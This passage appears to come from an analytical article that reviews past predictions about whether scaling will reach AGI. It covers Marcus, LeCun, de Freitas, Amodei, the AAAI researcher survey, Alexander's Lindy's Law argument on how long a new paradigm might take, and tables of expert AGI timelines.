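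The best-known prediction is Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large improvement on GPT-3. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't reach AGI. GPT-4 doesn't refute that claim, since few people think GPT-4 was AGI. But anyone who took the title as a forecast for the next year or two was misled.

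Marcus was more precise that June, in an exchange with Scott Alexander. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he put the chance that AI needs one at 90%. Alexander, who was defending scaling, also thought a paradigm shift more likely than not, at 60%. They differed more on whether AI will need to manipulate symbols, which Marcus put at 80% and Alexander at 34%.

Marcus supported his figure with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that 442 researchers had just published. Bigger models did better on many of the tests but not all, and the researchers concluded that the rest would need new approaches, not just scale. Four months later, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues took 23 of the tests on which models had not beaten the average person and prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI's Codex then beat the average person on 17 of them, so the new approach that most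 of these tests needed was a change to the prompt.

Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a future "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films. Current models can read whole novels, and some accept hours of video, but they don't meet his condition because they have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. Nobody is likely to build the model that would test his claim, because companies have found cheaper ways to improve their models than relying on size alone.

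Marcus said it would be a paradigm shift if the field began using language models as one component of a larger system, with a memory that the system could write to and read from. Today's agents keep notes in files and call other programs, so he could claim that the shift has happened. But he had in mind a memory for symbolic propositions, and the notes are mostly ordinary prose. The two sides could therefore agree on how agents work and still disagree about whether the shift has happened.

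Yann LeCun's most famous example of what language models can't learn was more clearly wrong. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind about a year later.

LeCun's argument partly depended on the example. He was making a claim about what text contains, based on his sense of what people don't bother to write down rather than on any measurement. Apparently people write enough about spilled drinks and moved furniture for a model to work out the rest. His case about robots still holds, because answering a question about a table is much easier than clearing one. In the same interview, he said it would be fine if the field took five or ten years to see that his approach was right, which means sometime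 between 2027 and 2032.

### Predictions that scaling would soon be enough

Marcus opened his 2022 essay with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, who was on the other side of the debate. In 2016 Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Six years later it had not replaced any radiologists.

Nando de Freitas said that the game was over in May 2022, two days after DeepMind announced Gato. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* explains that Gato was a single model trained on many different tasks, so it could both play Space Invaders and hold a conversation. B&T, a trade magazine, reported that it did more than 600 tasks as well as an ordinary person. DeepMind itself claimed only that Gato reached at least half an expert's score on about 450 of 604 tasks.

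De Freitas gave no date for AGI, so his main prediction can't have failed yet. He made claims that are easier to check in a second message, which The Next Web reproduces. He wrote that big networks "have no issue" creating and manipulating symbols, and that research on problems such as memory was necessary but philosophy about symbols was not. This has held up well in mathematics, where language models reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad without a symbolic checker. In the same message he recommended S4, a design for handling long sequences that doesn't use attention. He was evidently willing to replace the transformer, although Marcus took him to be saying that AI needed no paradigm shift.

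Some forecasts about GPT-5 were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In March 2023 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote that GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to be AGI. Marcus noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted to having no idea how the model would turn out. Two years later, some AI researchers thought progress had slowed so much that GPT-5 would never appear, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. OpenAI released it in August 2025. It was better than GPT-4 in almost every way but fell well short of the standard in *A Definition of AGI*.

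The dates in Dario Amodei's AI predictions are now arriving. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", a claim that would not be false if AGI came later. Anthropic made a firmer prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that powerful AI systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", as Sarma and colleagues report. Amodei has described such a system as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Models now arguably meet that description in mathematics, but it is hard to reconcile with how they did on Epoch AI's own work in November.

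The most accurate forecasts came from people who extended measurable trends. Sarma and colleagues explain that agents would complete week-long software projects in the late 2020s if METR's long-run trend held, and in late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent trend held. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon reached about a working week in September 2026. This supports the view that progress would continue, but a successful forecast about software tasks doesn't show that the same methods will reach general intelligence.

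Experts who relied on judgement did worse on mathematics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. By November 2026, fourteen years before that deadline, AI had solved one such problem and helped a mathematician solve another. Even the more confident quarter may have expected this to take longer, but they were not asked about earlier dates.

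### The survey behind "76% of researchers"

Critics of scaling often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran for its report on the future of AI research. According to the report's chapter on AGI, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The survey got 475 responses, about 20% of them from students (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose AGI, not of all 475. People with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to choose it.

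The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the sample. Respondents could answer "unlikely" because they think language models need a better memory, because they think the models need to be combined with explicit rules, or because they think neural networks are a mistake. Only the third group, and perhaps the second, is predicting a new paradigm. Even someone who expected AGI in 2030 from a transformer with continual learning would have counted towards the 76%.

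The meaning of "current AI approaches" was also changing during the study, which ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and some respondents may have considered it a current approach while others considered it a departure from scaling. Live Science narrowed the phrase to large language models and put "dead end" in its headline, a stronger claim than respondents had agreed to.

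The survey shows that confidence in scaling alone was a minority view among the academics who answered. That matters when company leaders write as though the question were settled, especially because, as Fortune points out, their predictions help justify enormous spending on hardware. But the respondents' judgement about methods was not obviously better than the companies'. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. The Olympiad results came only a few months later. Olympiad problems test only one kind of reasoning, but one would expect symbolic methods to have an advantage on them.

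Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who helped to organise the report, gave Live Science a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on how many researchers share it. He thinks networks of this type represent concepts poorly, so they have to be huge and still have gaps. His evidence is that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs with odd strategies that the programs evaluate wrongly. This is good evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still lack a concept that a beginner has. Researchers can test whether more training removes such gaps or only moves them.

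Later surveys have mostly asked experts when AGI will come rather than what it will take. A useful survey would ask whether it will take scaling alone, scaling with better memory and training, or a new basic idea, with a separate option for each.

### How long a new paradigm might take

In a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI must be decades away if, as critics claim, AI needs a new paradigm.

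He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for a certain time can be expected to last about as long again. The usual justification is that we have no reason to think we are near the start or the end of the interval between two landmarks. If so, the share of the interval that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When t years have passed since the last landmark, the chance of waiting more than s further years for the next is

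t / (t + s)

The transformer is nine years old. By this formula, the chance of waiting more than nine further years for another idea of that size is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the idea arrives by 2029. Alexander highlights the 25% because some believers in language models expect AGI to take about three years anyway.

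The same formula that gives the short waits also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years, until after 2053, and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. Alexander mentions the heavy tail but doesn't work out these figures.

The rule can also be combined with the probabilities from 2022. Marcus's 90% leaves a 10% chance that no new paradigm is needed. Adding the 90% × 25% chance that one is needed and arrives within three years gives about 33%. Alexander's 60% gives 55%. These are the chances that no sufficiently large idea is still missing in 2029, not that someone has built AGI by then.

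The result depends heavily on which landmark one starts from. Alexander's own list gives the following:

| Last landmark | Years ago | 25% chance within | Median wait | 25% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
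| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander chooses the transformer and deep learning because LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong at about those points. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks the mistake goes back to the 1960s gets a median in the 2080s. Long waits have also happened in practice. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, the rule would have given the same wait as it does today, but the next landmark on Alexander's list was 34 years away.

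The formula estimates the wait for any idea as large as the transformer, but the next one may not be what AGI needs. It might greatly improve how AI handles video, for example, without helping it learn on the job. Demis Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two breakthroughs of that size. If it needs two, and each has an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in that time is about 6%. The chance is lower if researchers need the first before they can start on the second.

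But AI has far more researchers than it had in 2017. If their number has doubled every three years and continues to do so, the field would need only 2.7 years to do as much work as it has done since the transformer appeared. An estimate based on work rather than elapsed time would therefore put the median wait at 2.7 years instead of nine, with a 25% chance of waiting more than 5.6 years instead of 27.

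Alexander doesn't go that far, because good ideas may get harder to find. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, so advances come at a fairly steady rate. For example, in 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, yet the doublings had continued. Alexander expects AI to beat Lindy's Law because its growth has been exceptional, and he calls the rule "a useful upper bound". It isn't a bound in the ordinary sense, given what it implies about 27 years.

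Extra researchers only help if they look for new paradigms, but Alexander also says in the essay that leading companies won't risk pursuing them while scaling still works. If he is right, most of the field's growth has gone into improving the current approach, and the search for alternatives has sped up much less. But he may be too pessimistic about the companies. In a remark quoted in the blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, Hassabis describes Google DeepMind's effort as split about evenly between scaling and new ideas.

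AI could do some of the searching for a new architecture. But Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of the sceptical view, in which current models can neither reach AGI nor invent the architecture that would. Epoch AI's October test gives this version some support, since two models fell far short of a training method devised by humans. But models have found algorithms for matrix multiplication and other problems, which is evidence against it. Genewein and colleagues list as open questions whether training on human data confines a model to human concepts and how far anyone can anticipate a paradigm shift.

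Finally, Alexander argues that a new idea could be put to use faster than the transformer was. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up. They already have the computers now, so an idea from 2030 could be running at full scale soon afterwards. This argument applies well to something like JEPA, which runs on the same chips as a language model and can learn from existing video, but poorly to an agent that has to learn from months of its own experience or a design that suits different hardware. The companies would also have to recognise the right idea, which the field has often been slow to do.

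If scaling stalls, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try existing proposals. Recovery could take longer. After expert systems collapsed, the decline lasted more than a decade even though neural networks were already available. Computers were too slow then, which is less of a problem now, but investors who had just lost a lot of money on one paradigm might not pay to try five others.

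### Expert timelines

Sarma and colleagues collect forecasts made by several methods:

| Forecaster | Made in | What is forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's comparison with the brain | 2020 | AI with very large economic effects | About 2050 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 2020 | AGI, by the site's criteria | About 2070 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
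| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Yann LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI | "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's criteria | About 2033 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level performance in several fields | 2027 or 2028 |

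These dates are medians, except for LeCun's and Amodei's. They have mostly moved closer, and the Metaculus date moved by 37 years in about six years. Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, so its date isn't directly comparable with the researchers'.

The 2023 survey is the largest, with 2,778 participants, but its answers aren't consistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation. Yet respondents put full automation of occupations 69 years after that point. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but that can't be the whole explanation, because respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Apparently people think of different things when asked about tasks than when asked about jobs. The survey also predates reasoning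 models, although its results weren't published in a journal until October 2025.

Another reason to treat AGI forecasts with caution is that forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, according to an analysis of limited data cited by Sarma and colleagues. The 2023 median, 24 years ahead, falls within that range.

LeCun's forecast is the most useful counterexample to the idea that needing a new paradigm makes AGI remote. He has argued for years that language models can't get there, yet his central estimate is within about ten years of Amodei's. He expects the missing ideas to come fairly soon, and he is trying to supply them himself, which may make him optimistic. Other critics expect AGI to take longer. Sarma and colleagues describe one group who expect it in the 2030s or 2040s after some targeted innovations, and a more sceptical group who think it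 needs a radical departure and may not arrive until the 2050s or later. Both groups say that scaling isn't enough, but they disagree about how much is missing. Alexander's choice of landmark depends on the same question.
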